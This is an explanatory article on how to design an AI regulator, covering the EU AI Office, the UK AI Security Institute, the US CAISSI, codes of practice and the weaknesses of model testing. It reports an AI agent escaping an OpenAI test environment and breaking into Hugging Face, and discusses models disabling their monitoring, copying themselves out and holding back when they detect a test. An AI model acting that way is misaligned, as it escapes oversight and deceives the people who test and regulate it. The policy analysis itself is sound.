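# How to design an AI regulator: independence, money, staff, flexible rules and work with companies, researchers and the public

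## What an AI regulator is and which bodies do the work now

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power to set, apply or enforce binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Such bodies are new and few. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, holds some of the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the Commission has been able to fine them. Britain and the United States have no comparable national body. Their governments rely on centres that test and study AI models but cannot give companies orders.

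There are already many principles for safe AI. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four for international agreement in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers, meaning the companies that train AI models, should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have grounds to trust that AI is a force for good. A company can agree with these principles without changing what it does. They become binding only when somebody works out what they require of a company, checks whether it complies, and can act if it does not.

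### What a regulator does

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency for vehicle safety, is a familiar example of a regulator. Its staff crash cars with dummies inside into walls, analyse the results, publish them and set national standards (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Carmakers must meet those standards.

The AI Office's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. They mainly concern general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and power products such as chatbots. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a series of increasingly severe steps. The office can demand documents, including summaries of a developer's training data. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts and ask for access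 to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding information or access. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. A case can also end without a fine if the developer offers commitments in talks with the office and the Commission makes them binding.

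The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents.

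Much of a regulator's work is less visible than investigations. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives the office tasks that include building methods to evaluate models, watching for unforeseen risks, collecting complaints, helping to write guidance, and encouraging codes of practice. A code of practice shows in detail how a company can meet a legal duty, and is easier to revise than a law.

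### Ministries, standards bodies and safety institutes

A ministry makes policy for a whole field and answers directly to a politician. A regulator applies existing law to particular companies, usually at some distance from ministers, so that political connections do not decide cases. Ministries are also easy to rearrange. In July 2026 the British government broke up its science and technology department and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). A ministry can also act as a regulator, as in South Korea, where the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the country's general AI law.

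A standards body agrees on ways to measure or build things, which companies are mostly free to adopt. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, keeps the country's official time and has shaped its standards for data encryption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Standards bodies can't punish companies, but regulators can come to depend on them. When the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, it tied the delay to when technical standards would be ready, as Christoph recounts. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

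An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies AI models but cannot bind companies. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers test leading models before and after release. They also study questions such as how well a model's safeguards resist misuse and whether a model could copy itself without permission, and they share their findings with the British and allied governments. The US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), sits inside NIST and tests models under voluntary agreements with companies.

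One argument for leaving such a body without powers is that companies may show more to a research partner than to an inspector. AISI says its close collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop their models. But companies can withdraw access they give voluntarily. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that in October 2026 AISI "once again" had access to major American models before release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributed the British government's latest round of evaluations to work with the developers and the US government. AISI's access therefore depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and, it seems, of the US government.

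The limits are clearest when a test goes badly. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could only advise developers that month not to release a system whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the government's new measures contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". As of September 2026 the UK still had no general AI law, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out.

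### Five terms for judging a regulator

Capacity means the staff, money, information, legal powers and speed that a body needs to do its job. The AI Office, for example, can legally request a model's source code, but Christoph considers the unit that oversees the riskiest models small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators even smaller.

Formal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms for the people in charge, limits on dismissing them and a separate budget. The AI Office has little of it, since it is part of a Commission department and works under that department's annual plan. Actual independence is how far a body decides in practice without instruction from politicians or companies. It can shrink even if the law doesn't change. For example, CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited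 in an ABC News story.

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. An agency that softened a worrying test result to protect a company's product launch would be captured, even if nobody had taken a bribe. Some critics of CAISSI's new arrangement fear that officials will similarly tone down findings in deference to the technology industry, but the story gives no example of an altered result.

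In its intermediary role, a regulator carries information, evidence and concerns between AI developers, the wider industry that builds on their models, researchers and the public. The forum that advises on the AI Act has two chairs for this reason, and in November 2026 its members elected one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. Safety institutes can also play this role. For example, CAISSI worked with Scale AI on a chemistry test for AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

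### Why AI is hard to regulate

Developers know far more about their models than any government does, including how they trained them, what their own tests found and what went wrong along the way. Outsiders start with whatever developers choose to publish. In November 2026, New York's state government launched a testing programme with more than 80 scientists, but the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A state law will require large developers to publish more from January 2027, though it will not give outsiders access to unreleased models.

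Unreleased models matter because they can also cause harm. In July 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) calls it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The agent had escaped from a testing environment inside OpenAI that no regulator was monitoring.

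Models also change within months, much faster than laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Developers of general-purpose models first had duties under it in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce those duties only a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Before these duties took effect, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that this threshold was going out of date because smaller models were becoming more capable. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law, but this helps only if it notices in time that a change is needed.

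Up-to-date rules would not be enough if nobody knew how to check that a model is safe. Crash tests work because engineers understand what a collision does to a body, but there is little equivalent knowledge for AI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a letter from AISI that Burnham made public in November 2026. AISI wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also suggested, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. An AI regulator therefore has to make decisions on weaker evidence than a car regulator would accept.

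AI is also hard to regulate because one model can serve a bank, a hospital, a school and a hacker. Novelli and colleagues observe that banking supervisors have long experience of checking the statistical models banks use. But those supervisors know little about hospitals, and a new agency for AI alone might know AI well and each industry poorly. Even within one subject, harm depends on the user. The chemistry test from CAISSI and Scale AI has 600 questions whose answers could help with either legitimate or dangerous work. Its researchers ran about 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) through the test, and the models answered most questions even when they had identified the possible danger. It is hard to write a rule for such questions, because refusing to answer them would also turn away chemists doing legitimate work.

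The EU divides the work among several bodies. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, products that developers build on their own models, and AI inside the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise other AI systems within their borders, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. This puts expertise on models in one place, but a failure in a hospital tool that one company built on another's model, for example, can concern two regulators.

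### The main bodies in late 2026

The table covers the three bodies that matter most for frontier models, and two national authorities for comparison.

| Body | Parent body | Founded | Can it bind companies? | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology | 2024 | Yes, since August 2026 for general-purpose models; the Commission imposes the fines | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
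| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | 2023 | No | Testing frontier models and advising government |
| CAISSI (United States) | NIST, within the Commerce Department | 2024, as the US AI Safety Institute | No | Testing models for national security risks; industry's point of contact in government |
| Spanish Agency for the Supervision of AI | Spain's ministry for digital transformation | 2023 | Yes, under the AI Act | Supervising AI systems in Spain that fall outside the AI Office's remit |
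| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | None; it is a ministry | 2017 | Yes, under the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI policy, promotion and enforcement |

Names are a poor guide to what these bodies do. CAISSI was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026, but its listed tasks barely changed with the second renaming. The list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the one in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* on the 2025 change, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre also has no law of its own, though a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*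 (2026).

Several of these bodies must also promote the industry. The AI Office must support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness. Only two of the six units on the European Commission's organisation chart for the office have regulation or safety in their names. CAISSI's duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Promoting an industry teaches officials how it works, which is useful to a regulator, but it also gives them a reason to hesitate when a promising product looks dangerous. Anyone designing a regulator should at least decide which duty comes first.

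### The questions a designer must answer

Huq (2026), in *Regulatory Design Choices for AI*, divides the design of AI regulation into what the law targets (computing power, data or models), who regulates, and what legal form the rules take. Huq thinks scholars have neglected the "what" and the "who". Somebody setting up an actual institution also has to find it money, people and information, which makes for a longer list:

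1. What must a company do, concretely, to satisfy a principle such as human control, and who works that out?
2. Should an existing government body take on the work, or does it need a new one?
3. Which parts of the job, if any, can industry-run or private bodies do?
4. What stops politicians from dictating decisions about particular companies?
5. Who pays for the regulator, and can the payer use the money as a threat?
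6. How can a public body hire and keep technical staff whom AI companies also want?
7. How can the rules keep up with the models without leaving companies to guess what the law requires?
8. How does the regulator find out what developers know?
9. What part should independent researchers and the public have, beyond answering consultations?
10. How can an outsider tell whether the finished body is able to do its job?

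## Turning safety principles into requirements companies can follow

The first of Burnham's four principles, human control over AI systems, does not specify what a company has to do. A developer could argue that it meets the principle with a shutdown switch, staff who watch what the model does, or tests in which the model accepts correction. Choosing between these measures takes technical work that continues long after a law has passed, and most of that work is not enforcement.

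### The work besides enforcement

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* contains an unusually full list of this work. Obernolte and Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, published the draft law in June 2026. It would write the centre now called CAISSI into law and give its director 27 duties. The table groups the main duties, adds the incident reports the centre would receive under another part of the draft, and marks which tasks need legal force.

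| Task | What the centre would do | Does it need legal force? |
|---|---|---|
| Defining measurable requirements | Write guidelines and metrics; advise the commerce secretary, who could set risk thresholds and test methods by regulation | Not for guidelines; yes for thresholds |
| Testing models | Evaluate American and foreign AI systems | Not for released models; yes for guaranteed access to unreleased ones |
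| Giving guidance | Publish tools and advice on security, AI-generated content and recovery from cyber incidents | No |
| Tracking incidents | Receive developers' reports, review them and send Congress a yearly summary | Yes |
| Supporting other regulators | Give agencies the means to run their own evaluations; help states where appropriate | No |
| Measurement research | Catalogue the metrics in use and test whether they work | No |
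| Advising government | Advise the president and the commerce secretary; send recommendations straight to the National Security Council | No |
| Working with foreign counterparts | Share test methods with allies and coordinate standards | No |
| Overseeing licensed verifiers (private auditors that the government approves) | License them, review their audits and revoke licences | Yes |

Only one of the 27 duties, overseeing licensed verifiers, mainly involves using legal power over others. A safety institute with enough staff could do nearly all the rest.

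Incident tracking shows why some of the work still needs to be mandatory. A developer that reports its failures looks worse than rivals that keep quiet, so a voluntary register would probably fill slowly and unevenly. Under the draft, developers would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which means theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a failure of its safeguards, or a loss of control over it. They would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each day a report was late could cost the developer up to $1 million.

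The EU's code of practice, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July would probably fall under the five-day limit.

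The American draft also gives up a power that most regulators have. When companies share information with the centre under its list of duties, no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerns. The argument for this ban is that companies will share more if the information can't be used to regulate them. But the centre could then learn of a danger in confidence and be unable to offer it as grounds for a rule. The ban may also conflict with the duty to refer problems from audits to the attorney general, so the drafters would need to make clear that it doesn't cover audit reports. A safety institute can work under a restriction like this, but a regulator needs to be able to act on what it knows.

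The centre's long list of duties is also a problem. It would have to identify which occupations should have priority for AI training and study how government could use AI against fraud. This work may be worthwhile, but it would take staff away from testing models. Obernolte told a House committee in June that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the $20 million a year that a narrower bill offered, Roll Call reported.

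Congress has not passed the draft. Its drafters split it into separate bills and moved the safety rules into one called the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte hoped to bring to a vote in December as part of a recombined package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

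### From the AI Act to the code of practice

EU law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A risk is systemic if it comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on a model. Developers must also evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

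These words are too general for an engineer to act on. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, makes them more specific by naming several systemic risks that every developer following it must assess. These include large-scale cyberattacks, help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control is the closest match to Burnham's first principle, so it makes a good example.

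For loss of control, a developer must first describe how the harm could come about. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. To decide, it must define "risk tiers", which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can already do. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities, safeguards may fail and the model may improve after the assessment. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has strengthened its safeguards and assessed the model again.

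No one submits evidence about a particular model at this stage. The drafters judged what the law requires, and the main thing lost is a common standard of acceptable risk. Each company sets its own risk tiers and explains why they are safe enough, so two developers could both follow the Code while accepting quite different probabilities of the same disaster. There is a reasonable case for this, since nobody knows the right limit and a wrong one would give false comfort to everyone who stayed below it. But the AI Office must judge each company's reasoning separately, which takes far more skill than comparing a result with a published limit.

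Companies that do not sign the Code may show in some other way that they comply with the law. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

### From the code to a company's own documents

A company that signs must write a safety and security framework explaining how it manages these risks across all its models. The framework sets out the tiers, the safeguards each tier calls for, who is responsible, and when the company expects to build a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows what such a document can look like and takes most of its content from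 the Code.

Companies' safety frameworks are sets of promises that their own managers judge first, so the promises are likely to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. On loss of control, they typically described open research directions rather than safeguards.

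These scores need careful reading because they measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and one of the researchers also led the earlier work that supplied the criteria. The study also came out before the Commission could enforce anything, and it acknowledges that low marks may be natural in a young field. Still, the pattern fits companies' incentives. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework. A company that has promised only to "consider" pausing development can hardly break that promise, so a careful lawyer will prefer vague wording.

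For each model, the company must also send the AI Office a model report by the time the model reaches the market. This report contains most of the evidence. In it, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, when that explanation would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. It must also give the results of all relevant tests and compare the model's risks with and without safeguards. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must justify that. The office can accept a report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version straight away.

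Even a full report leaves out most of what happened in testing. The company must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model tried to disable its own monitoring in one run out of every hundred, five random runs would miss the behaviour about 95% of the time. The Code partly covers this gap, because the company must also include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the office can ask for more samples. But the company decides which runs matter, at least initially.

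The company also judges whether the risk is acceptable. To protect that judgement from commercial pressure, the Code recommends that at least one executive who does not also run research or products monitor the risks. Stelling and colleagues gave companies a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. The public sees less than the regulator, since companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The American draft would require large developers to publish their frameworks in full, apart from redactions that they justify.

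### From dialogue to a formal order

The AI Office reads these documents and then talks to the company. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, such "technical compliance dialogues" are the office's "first tool of choice". The office held them for a year before it had formal powers, and expects to continue or increase them. It may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

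In a dialogue, the company explains itself to officials who can ask follow-up questions, which a written report doesn't allow. Both sides can also admit uncertainty more easily than in a legal dispute. But outsiders cannot readily see whether a conversation about weak loss-of-control tests led to better tests or just to a more polished explanation. Christoph warns that if these talks produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them. As a simple protection, the office could insist that a company include whatever it agrees to in a dialogue in its next model report, where others can check it.

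Officials can formally request information from the company, then evaluate the model, and finally order the company to add safeguards or withdraw the model. An alert from the independent experts on the office's scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation. An evaluation greatly changes the evidence because officials and the experts they appoint no longer depend on the company's choice of tests.

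At this stage, the office can lose time and miss anything it did not ask about. A request for test results on loss of control, for example, will not turn up an incident that the company filed under cybersecurity. The office must also know which models it has authority over, because those on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. A company may also release a new model before the office finishes investigating the old one, so the findings would concern a model that fewer people use.

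### Why measurement is the weak link

Until the AI Office tests a model itself, it relies on what the company reports about its own tests. Even honest tests measure frontier models poorly. In July 2026, three former officials and policy researchers, including a former chief AI adviser at NIST, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". They pointed to benchmarks that saturate, results reported without their uncertainty, and certificates for systems that later change.

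A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. It saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it. Suppose a company defines its next loss-of-control tier by a score on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 98% of them. The model is at least as good as the hardest tasks require, but the score doesn't show how much better it is, and the next model will score about the same. The company needs harder tasks, which take time to write, while models continue to improve.

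Uncertainty is less visible and probably easier to fix. Suppose testers ask a model 20 times to copy itself to an outside server and it fails every time. The model may still be able to do it, because a model that succeeded in 14% of attempts would fail 20 times in a row about once in 20 such tests. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

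Repeated attempts make this worse. If each attempt has a 14% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 78% chance of at least one success, and neither an attacker nor an AI agent has to stop after one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records results from weapons-related tests that already allow for this by counting success within five attempts. A report that gives only "0 out of 20" leaves all this out. The Code mentions sample size and statistical significance only as examples of how to show that a test is sound, so the AI Office would have to press companies for them.

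A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Models often do better with good instructions, extra tools, more computing time or further training, and testers call the effort to bring out these hidden abilities elicitation. Under the Code, developers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and match what a likely attacker could manage. Two teams that put in different amounts of effort can still reach different conclusions about the same model. Testing for loss of control is harder because a model may recognise that it is in a test and hold back, which the Code counts as a form of deception. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence about the models that would worry a regulator most.

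Tests of AI agents have another gap, because testers often check only the result. If an agent books the right flight, it may pass the test even though it made a serious mistake along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers would find the mistake only by checking every step. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

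Finally, models change after testing. A developer may train a model further, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer on each task. Under the Code, a company must update its report before releasing a deliberate change that seriously weakens its case for safety, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. Similarly, the American draft would give licensed verifiers seven days to warn the centre after concluding that one of their earlier findings no longer held. Both rules are sensible, but they work only if somebody recognises that a change matters, which can be hard to know without running the tests again.

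All this makes some apparently clear legal standards hard to apply. The American draft defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a model escaping its developer's control. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier would have to sign an opinion on whether the developer's corrections were adequate by this standard. The threshold of 50 people is precise, but nobody can yet measure the probability of crossing it, and the benefits are not much easier to estimate.

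The gaps in the science give governments some reason to delay fixed numerical limits, but much less reason to delay requirements to report how many times testers tried, how hard they tried and what result would have stopped the release. Companies can meet these reporting requirements now, and their answers would help to build the missing science, especially if a regulator asked every developer to run the same tests. Measurement research also belongs among a regulator's main tasks, because a regulator that leaves it to the companies will end up checking them with their own tools.

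### How failure shows

A regulator can work on every step of this process without making any model safer. Christoph fears paperwork that satisfies the law but contains no safety information anyone can act on. Someone who knows what to look for can see signs of this problem fairly early.

One problem is a report that repeats the Code's wording. The quickest way to check for this is to read the passage where the company must name the conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. A useful answer gives an observable event, such as the model completing a particular hacking task without help, while a copied answer mentions material changes in capability, which could apply to any model. Templates such as METR's help smaller developers, but they also make it easier to produce a complete document without thinking about the risk.

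A regulator will take longer to notice tests that never change a decision. Companies must explain in each model report how they decided to go ahead, so the AI Office could count how often a test result led a company to delay a release, restrict access or add a safeguard. A count of zero for one model means little, because the company may have fixed the problems earlier. But if every model from every company passes for two years, the tests are probably too easy or the companies are moving their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. The Code now requires companies to log every change to their frameworks and the reasons for it, and a regulator should read those logs before the frameworks.

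A lack of reports can also signal a problem. A developer with millions of users and no incident reports in a year is more likely to have missed problems than to have had none. CAISSI, the government's own testing centre, has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped, according to the Associated Press. Without those reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is testing less, finding nothing, or finding things that officials would rather keep quiet.

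## Deciding between existing government bodies and a new one

A government can have either an existing body or a new one read model reports, request missing test results and decide whether developers' explanations are good enough. An existing body already has legal powers, offices and experienced staff. A new one can organise itself around AI, but it first has to get a budget, hire people and write procedures, and the rules may go unenforced in the meantime. It makes sense to identify what the existing bodies lack and then ask whether a new body would have it.

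### A capacity test for existing bodies

The test below takes the elements of capacity one at a time. It adds coordination, because several bodies usually share the subject already.

| Capacity | Question to ask about an existing body | Sign that it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Do its own staff understand AI models as well as the industry they supervise? | It needs the company's engineers to explain the company's evidence |
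| Information | Can it find out what developers know? | It learns of incidents from the news |
| Powers | Can it stop a harmful product, or only punish the company afterwards? | Its lawyers can describe the harm but can't name a law that covers it |
| Speed | Can it finish a case while people still use the model? | Nearly all its cases begin with a complaint |
| Coordination | When a case concerns several bodies, does one of them take the lead? | Companies get two different answers, or none |
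| Money | Did its budget grow when its duties did? | New work pushes out old work |

An existing body that falls short on one criterion may not need replacing. Parliament can add a missing power by amending a law, and a finance ministry can raise a budget. A new body would depend on the same finance ministry and recruit from the same small pool of experts, so creating one does not by itself fix a shortage of money or experts.

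The case for a new body is stronger when many existing bodies lack the same capability, because building it once should cost less than building it in each of them. It is also stronger when a task fits none of them. A banking supervisor, for example, has little reason to examine a model that no bank has started using. A government could hand part of the job to an industry body, but a public body would still have to supervise it.

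### Britain's shared model

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it. The government wants these regulators to deal with AI under the existing framework. On 4 February 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked three of them whether they could: the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law; the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, which regulates communications. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported their evidence.

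Underfunding was the clearest failure. The EHRC's budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that the freeze amounted to a 35% cut. On that figure, the EHRC would need about £26 million to do what it could do in 2012, before spending anything extra on AI. Because of underfunding, much of the regulators' enforcement comes after somebody has suffered harm. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that regulation could not keep pace with AI development.

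The regulators were fairly content with their powers. They thought the Equality Act already covered most discrimination by AI systems, and that they mainly lacked the resources to enforce it. But their evidence also showed gaps in their powers that more money would not fix. Their powers apply to particular uses of AI, once a system is in use. None of the three can refuse a new AI product or require approval before its release. Ofcom also has no power over the spread of misinformation on social media, because Parliament deliberately left harmful but legal content out of the Online Safety Act except where it harms children.

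Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed in July 2020, helps four regulators coordinate: Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. Their joint teams share knowledge and develop common views on subjects such as algorithms, digital advertising and end-to-end encryption. The forum costs little and needs no new institution, but most of the 13 or more regulators are outside it, including the EHRC and the medicines regulator.

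A forum also depends on whether its members are allowed to share information. Elizabeth Denham, the departing information commissioner, asked Parliament for legal routes for regulators to do so and for the power to carry out compulsory audits. She feared that otherwise technology companies could end up "running one regulator against another".

The witnesses in February wanted a stronger coordinating body and no single "super-regulator". They argued that because AI is a general-purpose technology, people who know a sector are best placed to judge what it does there. This is persuasive for most everyday harms. Somebody who suspects that a recruitment tool rejects disabled applicants needs an official who understands discrimination law, and the EHRC already employs such people. But the witnesses had an interest in the outcome, since a new regulator might take over some of their work and compete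 with them for funding.

Several committee members were drawn to a dedicated AI regulator. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI companies to the pharmaceutical industry, which also does great good and can do great damage. "We would not dream of not having a specific medicines regulator", she told the witnesses.

The comparison is imperfect because a regulator can test a medicine against its stated purpose, while a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses. It works better for dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with making weapons, whichever sector adopts it. These dangers fall outside the three regulators' powers, and AISI, which does test for them, cannot stop a release. Better coordination would not solve this problem, because none of the regulators has the necessary powers. Britain therefore has a reasonable case for keeping its sector regulators,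 funding them properly and giving some body legal powers over frontier models.

### Scoring capacity on paper

Governments tend to describe their own arrangements generously, so anyone designing a regulator needs a consistent way to compare them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. Assessors collect a country's official AI laws, strategies, guidance and budgets up to a fixed date and score them against 25 criteria in five categories. The framework is meant for comparing the EU and seven countries, including the UK and the US.

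Under the criterion of institutional capacity and authority, assessors first check whether the responsible body has a clear mandate and suitable legal authority, then consider its staff, expertise and stability of funding. They judge its independence and its ability to coordinate with others separately. A related criterion is whether a policy accounts for administrative costs, technical infrastructure, workforce needs and the burden on companies.

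Scores run from 1 to 5. Assessors give a 1 if a defined search finds no relevant provision, and a 2 if the government mentions the issue without a specific commitment or a responsible body. They give a 3 for a concrete but incomplete provision, and a 4 for a clear one that shows how the commitment works. A 5 requires documents that set out in detail who acts, by what procedure and, where relevant, subject to what review. If assessors cannot tell whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1, to avoid lowering a country's score because its documents are hard to find or translate.

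Anyone using the framework should look at the individual scores and be careful with the overall score. Each category counts for 20%, and capacity is one of six criteria in its category, so it makes up only a thirtieth of the overall score. A country with the lowest mark for capacity and perfect marks for everything else would score 4.87 out of 5. Prabhakar and colleagues consider the category and criterion scores more informative than the overall score.

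The framework also covers only what governments have written down. The documents would show the EHRC's frozen budget, but a regulator could earn credit for a promise to hire 70 specialists while it had almost no staff. The framework still needs testing to see whether different assessors reach the same scores. It is probably most useful before a law passes, as a list of things the drafters should specify.

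### Three public forms

EU countries usually choose sector regulators with a coordinating forum. The AI Act requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the national market. *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), by the Berlin policy research institute interface, reports that 19 countries had named or proposed their authorities by early 2026, and that 17 of them had divided the work among existing regulators. Germany and Hungary chose two each, Sweden 11, Ireland and Latvia 13 each, and France 14.

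This form can start quickly because the regulators already exist and know their industries. But each of them needs its own AI specialists, and a company that sells one product to banks and hospitals may have to deal with two interpretations of the same law. When Ireland named its 13 bodies in September 2025, it also announced a National AI Office, due by August 2026, to coordinate them and provide central technical expertise.

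A unit inside a ministry can also open quickly and use the ministry's lawyers, payroll and buildings. The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in much the same way, about six months before the AI Act came into force. By early 2026 the office had more than 125 staff, but it did not get its enforcement powers until August 2026.

A minister who controls the budget and staff of a unit inside a ministry can influence its work without giving an instruction about a case. The government can also move the unit whenever it rearranges departments, as happened to AISI in July. EU countries face a legal obstacle too, because the AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias".

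A separate agency can have its own staff, budget and legal identity, which makes its independence easier to protect, but it takes longer to build. Spain created its AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and the agency had about 30 staff by mid-2025. Spain then divided enforcement among seven bodies rather than giving it all to the agency.

An agency with one head can decide quickly, and everybody knows who is responsible, but a single appointment can change the agency's course. A commission brings several views to each decision and is harder to win over all at once, but it takes longer to agree, and its members can share the blame for a bad decision.

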